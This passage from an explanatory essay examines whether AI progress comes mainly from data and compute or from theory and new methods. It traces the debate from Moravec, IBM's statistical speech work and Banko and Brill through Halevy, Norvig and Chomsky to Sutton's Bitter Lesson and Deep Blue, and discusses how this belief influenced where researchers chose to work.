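# Data and compute versus theory in AI: the argument and how it shaped where researchers worked

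## What the claim says and why it matters to a choice of employer

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) think that AI systems improve mainly because people train them with more data and computing power, and only secondarily because of new theories or clever methods. The best-known statement of this view is a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Other researchers think that progress still depends mainly on new ideas, or soon will again.

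The dispute can affect where researchers work. The largest datasets and computers are expensive, and few organisations have them. A researcher who believes that data and compute matter more than theory therefore has a reason to leave a university or small company for one of those organisations.

### Compute, data and methods

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned, names computing power ("compute"), data, and better algorithms as three inputs to progress at the frontier. A network that learns to predict text shows what each does.

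A neural network consists of many simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a parameter. Given the words "the cat sat on the", the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. At first the parameters are random and the predictions are worthless. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next word, "mat", works out which way to move each parameter to make "mat" more probable, and moves each one slightly. It repeats this for billions of words. Researchers track the average error, which they call the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the loss as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text.

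The data here is the text, and compute is the amount of arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation, used in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A network with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Doubling the text doubles the arithmetic, which is one reason people refer to data and compute together as "scale". Everything else counts as method, including how the units connect, the rule for adjusting the parameters, and the choice of which text to keep.

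In this dispute, "theory" loosely covers mathematical understanding of why networks learn, models of the mind or of grammar that a programmer builds into a system, and newly designed methods generally. But a method need not come from theory in the strict sense. A team can try fifty variants on a large cluster of machines, keep whichever gives the lowest loss, and never find out why it works. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress similarly, with researchers supplying ideas and using computers to test which ones work. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), AI research judges results mostly by measured performance, while other sciences rely on peer review, citation and mathematical theory-building. So a believer in scale can value methods highly and still doubt that anyone will find them without running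 experiments.

### Three claims that people run together

"Scale is what matters" can mean any of these:

- **Necessity.** Without more data and compute, progress would stall.
- **History.** Growth in data and compute explains most of the progress so far.
- **Sufficiency.** Larger versions of simple, general learning systems will be enough, or nearly enough, to produce highly capable AI.

The usual argument that progress in AI requires data and compute rests on methods that had to wait for hardware. In *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (July 2017), the blogger Jeff Kaufman wrote up a talk with an unnamed researcher at one of the main industrial labs. The researcher thought hardware and data almost entirely set the limits on progress, and gave the example of backpropagation, the procedure for working out which way each parameter should move. People knew it decades before they had machines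 fast enough to make it useful. The researcher also thought that scientists of the mid-1950s, given the hardware and data of 2017, would have caught up within ten to twenty years, though nobody can test this. The backpropagation example supports the claim that a good idea can go unused for lack of machines, but not that ideas arrive on their own once the machines exist.

The historical part of the claim can be tested by measurement. Ho and colleagues estimated that compute contributed more than methods to progress in language models between 2012 and 2023, though the result depends on how one counts each contribution.

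*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, sets out the forecast that scale is sufficient. It discusses GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier network, and the benefits of size had still not run out, which surprised most observers, including Branwen. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will follow.

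*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, by the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), separates a weak version of the claim, in which error falls along a fixed curve as compute grows, from a strong one, in which new abilities unexpectedly appear as error falls. An experiment can refute the weak version, but they argue that none can refute the strong one, because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. This matters to someone staking a career on the strong version, because a disappointing model never rules out that a larger one will show new abilities. Bengio and colleagues call scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", so even the weak version may fail beyond the range that anyone has tested. Lower error may also be worth less than it costs. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

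One can consistently believe that large amounts of compute are necessary for building advanced AI but not sufficient. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, comes close to this position. In a November 2025 interview, he called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said that the field now needed fundamental research again (The Decoder, 2025). He expected scaling to keep bringing improvements, but said that "something important" would still be missing. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what AI can do. Safe Superintelligence has nonetheless raised $3 billion, which suggests that this return to research will still be expensive.

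### Effective compute, and why "which mattered more" has no single answer

Researchers measure the combined effect of better hardware and better algorithms as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the arithmetic, algorithmic efficiency doubles, and so does effective compute on the same hardware.

Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. These figures are invented but of the same order as the measured rates that Bengio and colleagues report. After three years, compute is 4³ = 64 times larger and efficiency 3³ = 27 times larger, so effective compute has grown 64 × 27 = 1,728 times. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, ln 64 + ln 27 = ln 1,728, or roughly 4.16 + 3.30 = 7.45. Compute therefore accounts for about 56% of the logarithmic growth.

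That figure depends on using logarithms. In ordinary units, the result depends on which input one counts first. If compute comes first, it raises the total from 1 to 64, a gain of 63, and efficiency then raises it to 1,728, a gain of 1,664. If efficiency comes first, it adds 26 and compute adds 1,701. A Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages an input's contribution over the possible orders. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values because the inputs in their model do not simply add up either.

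| Way of dividing the same growth | Compute | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary units, compute first | 4% | 96% |
| Ordinary units, efficiency first | 98% | 2% |
| Ordinary units, average of both orders | 51% | 49% |
| Logarithms | 56% | 44% |

Geneticists had this argument earlier, over genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, reprinted from 1974), Lewontin imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would be absurd. In *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026), Frank treats the algebra in general. We can always split the change in a product into two terms, but the split only describes the change. Reading causes into it takes further assumptions, which are partly subjective.

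Some related questions do have answers. *A geometric analogy to heritability*, a Macmillan textbook caption, calls it senseless to ask whether one rectangle's area is due more to its length or its width, but a group of rectangles may differ in area only because they differ in length. Likewise, if two networks used the same methods and one had a hundred times the compute, compute explains the difference between them. We can also ask what would have happened if one input had not changed. In the invented example, effective compute would have grown 27-fold without new machines and 64-fold without new methods, so holding either input fixed would have cut the final figure by more than 96%.

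The example also wrongly assumes that the two inputs grow independently. Some methods improve efficiency substantially only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small networks of two kinds and found that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM widened as compute grew. The efficiency of such a method can be stated only for a given amount of compute.

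Compute also helps researchers find better methods, because they need it to test ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this effect in its model, where investment in compute also leads to better algorithms. Methods can in turn make compute more useful. Ho and colleagues suggest that the transformer may have given developers a convenient way to use large amounts of compute, in which case some of the progress that seems to come from compute is due to a method.

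The estimates of algorithmic progress by Ho and colleagues include gains from both better training text and better use of text, because they cannot separate the two. Someone who thinks data matters more than theory would want to count the gains from better text as gains from data.

### From the claim to a job

Laid out as premises, the practical argument is short:

1. Progress in AI follows scale.
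2. A few organisations control the largest supplies of data and compute.
3. I want to advance AI, or to influence how it develops.
4. So I should work at one of those organisations.

The first premise fails if adding scale stops improving results, or if better methods let people make progress without more machines. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress through better methods. Its developers trained a frontier model even though export controls limited their access to high-end chips. This shows that a lab can compete without having the most compute, but the final training run still took 2.788 million hours of processor time, which few university departments could pay for.

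The evidence for the second premise is fairly strong. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute for a single frontier training run costs about $500 million, and cite an estimate that one company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at a given time. They also describe two developments that work against concentration. Developers can spread training over several sites, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation and has been done with as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it helps people follow the frontier rather than advance it. Gundlach and colleagues add a reason to expect concentration to persist. If the best methods bring the largest gains at scale, they benefit whoever already has the most compute.

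Not everyone shares the aim in the third premise. Many people study AI to understand it, or to apply it to problems with no large market. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers Nur Ahmed and Neil Thompson worry that an agenda led by industry could crowd out work in the public interest, such as research on public health. A large company's computers may be of little use to someone who wants to do that work. Others may want to influence AI without advancing it, such as a person who fears fast progress but wants a say in how a lab behaves.

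The argument is weakest in its final step, because compute's share of past progress does not measure how much difference one more person would make, which is what matters in choosing a job. Lewontin warned against the same mistake in genetics, where people took the heritability of a trait as a guide to how well a treatment could change it. Even if compute had accounted for 90% of progress so far, an extra researcher with a good idea could still matter a great deal, especially if everyone else was buying chips. An extra researcher can also make little difference. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, weighed up job offers in *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2022) and wanted to be at the forefront, but he found generative modelling crowded and wrote that the field "would probably evolve in the same way with or without me". Kaufman's anonymous researcher doubted that anyone could steer AI more than a few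 years ahead, since neglected areas would quickly catch up once hardware improved. Kaufman replied that this depends on how many of the best research directions somebody is already pursuing. If most go unexplored, one person's choice of direction can have lasting effects.

The boldest claim about scale is that it is sufficient, but this gives a researcher the weakest reason to join a lab with larger machines. If larger machines were all it took, the lab would need engineers, electricity and money, and one more scientist would hardly change the result. The reason to join is strongest for a researcher who thinks that scale is necessary but that ideas are still missing, because they need the machines to find out which ideas work.

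### Checking a motive

A researcher may join a large lab for pay, admired colleagues, freedom to choose problems or worry about safety, and several of these reasons may apply to the same employer. Joining therefore does not show that the researcher did so because of this argument.

What people wrote before or during the decision is stronger evidence than what they recalled later. After GPT-3 and its successors, having believed in scale early reflected well on a person's judgement, and people tend to remember believing in it earlier or more firmly than they did. Kaufman's note avoids this problem because it dates from almost three years before GPT-3. But it is second-hand, and it records what the researcher believed about progress, not why the researcher took the job. Jang's post, published in April 2022, is better evidence of a motive because it sets out the reasoning behind a choice of job.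 Public documents still need some discounting, because futuristic technology, as Jang remarks, helps a company recruit engineers, and this gives any employer a reason to advertise its ambitions.

What researchers asked for and gave up also helps show why they moved. A person who moves for money takes the highest-paying offer, regardless of compute. One who moves for colleagues follows a particular group, even to a place with less equipment. Someone who wants freedom asks about publishing and the choice of projects, and someone worried about safety compares the labs' policies. The clearest sign that scale was the reason is that a researcher asked how much compute came with the post and accepted an offer that was worse in other respects to get it. Few such cases are publicly documented, and most people have mixed motives.

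A researcher who joins a company with very large computing resources may not be doing so mainly because of the scale argument. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), a physicist who left a postdoctoral post at Berkeley for Anthropic, which has such resources, explains the change of field mostly by the wish for a direction with more chances for young people. One weakness of the account is that the physicist had meant to write it soon after joining but found the time only after resigning.

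## Early arguments for computing power and large datasets, 1976 to 2009

Decades before large language models, some AI researchers argued that a lack of computing power and data held the field back more than a lack of ideas. The argument for computing power came from work on robots and vision, and the argument for data came mostly from researchers working on speech and text. Colleagues told both groups that brute force was no substitute for science.

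### Moravec's comparison of computers with brains

Hans Moravec wrote the essay *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* in May 1976, while he was a graduate student at Stanford. He estimated that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times less powerful than the human brain, and he thought this gap explained much of the field's disappointing progress.

In one estimate, Moravec compared the speed of his laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, with that of human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the eye's output as an image of a million points. He assumed that the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, such as detecting edges, to each image and handles ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second. The PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation on an image that size, so it was 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million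 times too slow. Moravec then reduced the figure to about 100,000, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

Moravec's other estimate covered the whole brain and was based on how many different states a system can reach in a given time. In a microsecond, the PDP-10 could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions on one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, which gives 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 bits per microsecond. After discounting instructions whose order makes no difference, Moravec put the machine's maximum at about 10⁷ bits per second. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing every millisecond, which gives 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. The brain's figure is four million times the machine's, a ratio Moravec gave as "about a million".

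These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Moravec pointed out that if engineers rewired the PDP-10's components for each new task, it might reach 10¹² bits per second. That would shrink the gap to a factor of 40, but the design work would take a great deal of time.

Moravec expected computers to match the brain's power soon. The price of electronics had fallen tenfold every five years, and he thought cheap microprocessors would speed up the decline to a thousandfold in ten years. Matching a brain in 1976 would have taken about a million small computers at $1,000 each, or $1 billion, so he expected it to cost $1 million by 1986. This was far too optimistic, and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) instead expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s.

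Moravec thought his colleagues were wasting effort looking for methods that needed little computing, often with no evidence that such methods existed. He compared them to people designing a perfect aeroplane from first principles. With a weak engine, flight is nearly impossible, but with enough power even a shingle will fly, and designers can improve the wings once something is in the air. He also accused influential researchers of snobbery for wanting AI to resemble theoretical physics, with the laws of intelligence found first and the machine then easy to build. Others, he thought, kept quiet about the shortage of computing power because admitting it might threaten the field's funding.

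He did not think computing power would make ideas unnecessary. Faster machines would let researchers run rival schemes that were then impractical, compare the results and learn how to improve the schemes. Some recent models of AI progress also assume that compute helps people find better methods.

A reply from the same month, the unsigned *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), survives in a file under the initials JMC, presumably those of John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory. The reply expressed doubt that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. It suggested that existing computers might already achieve it if someone programmed them well enough, but allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

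The commenter also used Moravec's own numbers to dispute his claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and only needed faster machines. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Anyone who knew a brute-force solution to vision could therefore demonstrate it on a single picture in two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. This is a good objection to the claim that the solutions were known, but a weaker one to the argument about experiments, since a researcher who waits two days for each picture cannot try many programs.

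Moravec later granted in *ripples and puddles* that the idea of existing hardware being sufficient "can seem plausible for reasoning", but he called it preposterous for sight and hearing, which take in megabytes of raw data every second.

### How speech recognition became statistical

Speech recognition gave researchers a way to test how far data could replace expert knowledge. The field had a poor reputation in 1969, when John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter comparing its practitioners to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Liberman recalls in *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary, that Pierce thought a machine could not take general dictation without a native speaker's knowledge of English. After the letter, most American companies and academics kept to small problems or stayed out of the field.

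The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), started a speech project in 1971. A study group led by the AI pioneer Allen Newell had recommended that systems draw on six levels of knowledge, from the sound signal up to meaning (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014, *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*). Most of the teams relied on stored templates and hand-written rules, and several universities supplied linguists as consultants. At Carnegie Mellon University, the graduate student James Baker instead built a system called Dragon, which represented all the levels with one kind of statistical model, the hidden Markov model.

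A hidden Markov model treats speech as the output of a process that moves through a series of unobserved states, such as the successive sounds of a word. It has two sets of probabilities: how likely each state is to follow another, and how likely each state is to produce a given kind of sound. A program estimates these from transcribed recordings, so nobody writes them by hand. It starts with rough guesses and uses them to calculate how probable every path through the states is for each recording. From this it works out how often, on average, each state followed another and produced each kind of sound. It uses these averages to update the probabilities, and repeats the calculation until they settle. More recordings give better estimates, especially for rare sounds.

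At IBM, a group under Frederick Jelinek combined such a model of sound with a separate model of which words people tend to say. Given a sound signal A, the recogniser looks for the string of words W that maximises

P(A | W) × P(W).

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say them. To estimate the second, the group counted three-word sequences in a body of text. For example, if "at the" occurred 1,000 times and "at the end" 50 times, the estimated probability of "end" after "at the" would be 5%. But the group's vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences, and most never occur in any given text. A count of zero would stop the recogniser from accepting a sequence, so the group combined the frequencies of three-word sequences with those of word pairs and single words.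 More text leaves fewer sequences with a count of zero.

Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, calls Dragon "clearly the best" of the systems in ARPA's project, but the project did not settle the argument in favour of statistics. Another Carnegie Mellon student, Bruce Lowerre, built the Harpy system after comparing Dragon with the earlier rule-based Hearsay. According to the abstract of his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), Lowerre kept Dragon's network of states but removed the probabilities of moving between states. He limited the search to a few promising paths and added hand-made rules for how neighbouring words run together. Harpy handled a vocabulary of 1,011 words with a semantic error of 5%. Sutton's 2019 essay uses speech recognition as an example of statistics and computation beating human knowledge, but that description fits the following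 decades better than this project.

IBM entered the field more to sell computers than because of a theory of AI. As Jelinek tells it, the company worried that computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing power. Jelinek, an information theorist at Cornell, came to IBM almost by accident, after he forgot to arrange work for the summer of 1972 and phoned a former colleague there. Robert Mercer, a newly graduated physicist, had accepted a job in a different IBM group, but the company abolished that group before he arrived. ACL (2014), the professional association for computational linguistics, wrote that Mercer "took a chance" on the speech group. Neither account gives IBM's machines or data as a reason for joining.

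Jelinek and his colleagues at first felt sure that a grammatical model would beat their crude word counts. Management had lent the group three linguists, one of whom promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. In 1987 the group paid the University of Lancaster to produce a large collection of parsed sentences for a grammatical model. They wanted quantity, even if quality suffered somewhat, and preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists as annotators because they expected the errors to cancel out. Using parts of speech to predict the next word, however, brought no improvement. More elaborate models based on decision trees did help, but the group judged the gain too small to justify the effort. Jelinek adds that the huge amount of text on the internet has since weakened the case for them further.

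In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which existed in both English and French. An anonymous reviewer rejected its first paper on this work in 1988, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science". The method later came to dominate the field, but two of its inventors, Mercer and Peter Brown, left IBM in 1993 for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. At least ten members of the speech group eventually worked there. Mercer and Brown looked back on the translation project in a 2013 talk, *Twenty Years of Bitext*.

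This work relied on theory as well as data. Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses in information theory, and they replaced theory about grammar with theory about probability. Huang and colleagues credit the statistical framework, together with computing and training data, as the most significant driving force in speech recognition, without separating the three. Liberman gives more weight to methods. Jelinek's group compared algorithms on fixed data with a fixed metric, DARPA adopted the practice from 1986, and a very large number of small algorithmic improvements accumulated over several decades.

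### Banko and Brill's experiment

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research measured how simple methods perform when trained on much more data. They wanted a better grammar checker. Developing new learning methods or giving existing ones more sophisticated clues would have been expensive, so they first tried training an existing method on much more text.

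The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than", "among" and "between", or "its" and "it's". The program received a sentence with a marker in place of the word and had to pick the right one. Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label the training examples.

They compared four methods. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from nearby words as if each were independent of the others. The perceptron and winnow keep a weight for every clue and adjust the weights after mistakes, the perceptron by addition and winnow by multiplication. The fourth, a "memory-based" learner, picks the candidate that appeared most often in its training data between the word before the gap and the word after it.

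Banko and Brill collected a billion words from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts, literature and other prose, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They trained each method on increasing amounts of this text, from the first million words to the full billion, and tested it on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* that they had kept out of the training text. Average accuracy over ten sets of words was still rising at a billion words. Each tenfold increase in text added about the same number of percentage points, so accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text.

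They published those averages only as curves, but gave exact figures for two pairs of words in a further experiment. They trained ten naive Bayes classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, used them to label more text, and kept only the examples on which all ten agreed.

| Training text | "then" or "than" | "among" or "between" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words, correct labels | 96.24% | 81.83% |
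| The same, plus 10 million words with automatic labels | 96.20% | 83.35% |
| The same, plus 100 million words with automatic labels | 97.15% | 82.70% |
| The same, plus 500 million words with automatic labels | 95.88% | 82.48% |
| 1 billion words, correct labels | 98.78% | 90.21% |

Using a thousand times as much correctly labeled text removed about two thirds of the errors on the first pair and nearly half on the second. With automatic labels, accuracy rose a little and then fell, ending below its starting point on the first pair.

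In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill tested five learners, adding decision trees and a rule-learning method and leaving out naive Bayes. The memory-based learner was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, while the learner that had been worst at a million words improved significantly. The worst method with about 20 million words also beat the best with one million. For years, researchers had reported small differences between methods trained on a million words or fewer, and those comparisons might not hold with more text. Banko and Brill wanted the field to spend less effort on such comparisons and more on building large annotated collections.

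The change in the experiment's ranking of methods suggests that a method's value depends on how much data it has, much as the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM depends on compute. The experiment is sometimes taken to show that data matters more than algorithms, but it also supports emphasizing algorithms, because the methods could be ranked only if they performed differently.

Banko and Brill's results have other limits. Few tasks come with a billion free labels, and they estimated that having people check the part of speech of every word in a text that size would cost $15 million, though good tools might cut this a great deal. They also examined a sample of the errors winnow made after training on the full billion words. More text might have fixed 57% of them. In another 42%, the nearby words did not contain enough information to decide, so the program would have needed different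 clues, such as the sentence's structure or meaning. Banko and Brill also used existing methods without tuning them, so their results do not show what the same effort would have achieved if spent on inventing a new method.

### "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data"

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), three researchers at Google, extended the argument from one task to language in general. The title reverses that of a well-known essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner on why simple mathematics works so well in physics. The researchers thought that language might never have such simple formulas, noting that one incomplete grammar of English already ran to more than 1,700 pages. Pereira summarized the argument by saying that researchers should stop acting as if their goal were "extremely elegant theories", accept that the subject is complex, and use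 data.

The main example in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) was the growth of text collections. The Brown Corpus, which an earlier generation had been excited to use, contains a million words. In 2006 Google released counts of all sequences of up to five words from a trillion words of web pages. The new collection was worse in some ways, because nobody had corrected the spelling or grammar of the pages, but it was a million times larger and so contained many rare expressions that a small, clean collection would miss. The blogger Marques took from the article that simple models with a lot of data beat complex models with less, and that speech recognition and translation had succeeded because large training sets already existed "in the wild". The Canadian parliament, for instance, already had its debates translated, and IBM could use the translations.

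For the many tasks without ready-made labels, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* advised researchers to "follow the data" by using unlabelled text, which is much more plentiful, and choosing models that can grow with the data instead of summarising it in a few numbers. It therefore opposed the semantic web, a plan for people to add machine-readable descriptions to web pages, arguing that this would cost too much and that programs should learn the meanings instead.

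Search companies were unusually well placed to take this advice. They had already copied the web to index it, and they had large numbers of networked computers to process the copy. Their users also supplied information that outsiders could not collect. Huang and colleagues note that search engines received billions of queries a month, and that records of what people clicked on after each query made much better language models possible for voice search. Google gave away counts of five-word sequences, which university groups could use, but these contained far less information than the original pages and queries.

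In 1966 a committee led by Pierce recommended computational linguistics to the US government partly because its tools cost so much less than particle accelerators. By the 2000s the difference in cost was no longer obvious. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig recalls that after he gave a talk on Google's language models, Pereira, then a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, compared himself to a particle physicist and said that Norvig had "the only super-collider". Pereira moved to Google within a few years. His remark makes it plausible that the data attracted him, but Norvig does not say why Pereira moved.

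Some readers thought the article unfair to structured data. The Noisy Channel's *the unreasonable effectiveness of data* (2009) collected reactions from other blogs, including an angry one titled "Unreasonable Hypocrisy". That post's author agreed that there was a "goldmine" in messy data, but objected to presenting the matter as a fight between statistics and structure. The fuller quotation in SmartData Collective shows that he thought Google owed its success to a piece of machine-readable structure, the tag that marks a link between web pages. The point is fair, but people add links for their own reasons, so links are closer to the free data that the Google authors wanted than to the costly labelling they opposed.

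### Chomsky's objection and Norvig's reply

The linguist Noam Chomsky had opposed statistical models of language since the 1950s on two grounds. The first was that they could not work. In 1957 he argued that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would treat the two as equally remote from English, although only the first is grammatical. He also showed that a model that uses only a fixed number of preceding words cannot make a verb agree with its subject if enough words separate them.

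Norvig accepts the argument about agreement but says it applies only to that type of model. Other models assign probabilities to whole sentence structures and can connect distant words. On the two sentences, the evidence is against Chomsky. Pereira trained a model with word categories on newspaper text and found the first sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the second. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model, using books printed before 1955 so that they could not contain Chomsky's example, and found the first about 10,000 times more probable.

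Chomsky also objected that a model can predict well and still explain nothing. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, he complained of a new notion of success in science that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He had earlier compared simply gathering observations to collecting butterflies. A table of word frequencies may help predict the next word, but people don't choose their words by consulting such a table, and it doesn't explain why human languages have the form they do.

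Norvig replies that accurate description has always been a large part of science, and that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. He also thinks probability belongs in any account of how people understand language, because listeners must work out what a speaker probably meant from a noisy signal. One of his examples is the spelling rule "I before E except after C". In a trillion words of English, "cie" is nearly three times as common as "cei", so the rule is more accurate without its exception. Norvig concedes much of Chomsky's point when he admits that a much larger table of letter sequences would predict spelling better still without giving any concise insight into how spelling works.

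The remaining disagreement is about what linguistics is for, which the performance of a translation program can't settle, but it does affect the argument about where to work. Someone who wants to build systems that handle language has reason to follow the data to a company like Google. Norvig himself gave up logical rules for probability after trying to make them work for about 14 years, and he saw nobody switch the other way. A trillion words of web text are less useful to someone who wants to explain language in Chomsky's sense.

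Liberman thinks the same tools can serve both science and engineering. Pierce had wanted scientific understanding to come first, but Liberman suggests that decades of engineering may now allow rapid progress in the science. He compares programs that search huge collections of speech and text to the first microscopes and telescopes. The two aims have sometimes been hard to reconcile since then. In a July 2026 address to computational linguists, summarised in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote* (2026), Resnik said the field was suffering a "success catastrophe", in which the commercial success of large language models had thrown its research community out of balance.

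## Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" and its critics

The researchers who favoured data over grammar argued from their own work on speech and text. Richard Sutton made a similar argument about the whole of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he traced the essay to decades of watching colleagues write human knowledge into programs. He had given a talk on the idea about a year before publishing the essay.

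### The argument step by step

Sutton rests his conclusion on four observations about 70 years of research:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which applies much more computation to search and learning.

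Search here means working through many possible actions and their consequences. Sutton thinks search and learning can both use almost unlimited computation.

Sutton explains the pattern partly by the falling cost of computation. Most researchers work as if they would always have the computers they have now, and on a fixed computer, adding expert knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the others. Time spent encoding chess knowledge also leaves less time for improving the program's search, and researchers grow attached to the approach they have invested in.

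Suppose that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, a rate that Sutton used in the Sequoia interview. One team spends three years adding expert rules to its program, and the rules help as much as ten times more computation would. A rival team keeps its program general. After three years the rival can afford four times as much computation as at the start, so the first team's program is still better. After five years the rival can afford ten times as much and has caught up, and after ten years it can afford a hundred times as much.

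But the first team can buy new machines too, and if its rules work equally well on them, it keeps its tenfold advantage. Sutton's conclusion therefore depends on the claim that built-in knowledge makes extra computation harder to use. His reason is that such knowledge tends to complicate programs in ways that make them less suited to general methods. He accepts that the two approaches need not conflict in principle and says only that they have tended to in practice, so his argument rests mainly on the historical cases.

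### Chess

Sutton's first case is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In his account, most computer-chess researchers had relied on human understanding of the game, and when a simpler approach based on massive search beat their methods, they complained that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played.

Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, gives a similar account of the early decades of computer chess in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*. The first programs imitated human thinking. In the late 1970s, Chess 4.5 showed that speed might work better, and the best programs of the 1980s ran on special hardware or a supercomputer.

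These programs choose a move by minimax search. The program goes through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on to some depth, and gives each final position a score. It then works backwards on the assumption that it will pick the highest score on its own turns and the opponent will pick the lowest. Alpha–beta pruning removes most of this work, because once the program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore all the other replies to that move.

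Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in three minutes. Hsu estimates that pruning sped up a search of this size by a factor of up to 40 billion, so without it a three-minute search could have taken more than 200,000 years. Another refinement, which follows sequences of captures to their end, made a program play as well as one that looked four turns further ahead. It multiplied the number of positions by two to four, whereas looking four more turns ahead would have multiplied it by up to a thousand. Both refinements fit Sutton's conclusion because they are search methods that contain little knowledge of chess. They also gained more than any affordable increase in hardware could have.

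Deep Blue's chess knowledge went mostly into how it scored positions. In later notes on Sutton's essay, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many from expert analysis. For example, a rook behind a pawn that might capture an enemy pawn received about half the credit it would get on an open file. Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

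The team learned to value such knowledge after losing to Kasparov in 1996. Deep Blue was level with him after four games, but he then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone "apparently didn't suffice". For the rematch, his team decided to put as much adjustable chess knowledge on the chip as possible and to treat speed as secondary. The design slides on the Hot Chips conference site list the same priorities, along with the aim of including every evaluation term found in chess books. More work on the software could have made the search two to four times faster, but the team worked on chess knowledge instead. They also adjusted the weights of the features between games.

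The two matches do not isolate the effect of knowledge, since the 1997 machine was also faster. Sutton is right that programs built to imitate human players lost to programs built around search. But the best team in the field, which already had enormous computing power, thought more chess knowledge would help it more than additional speed would. People usually take the opposite advice from the essay.

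### Go

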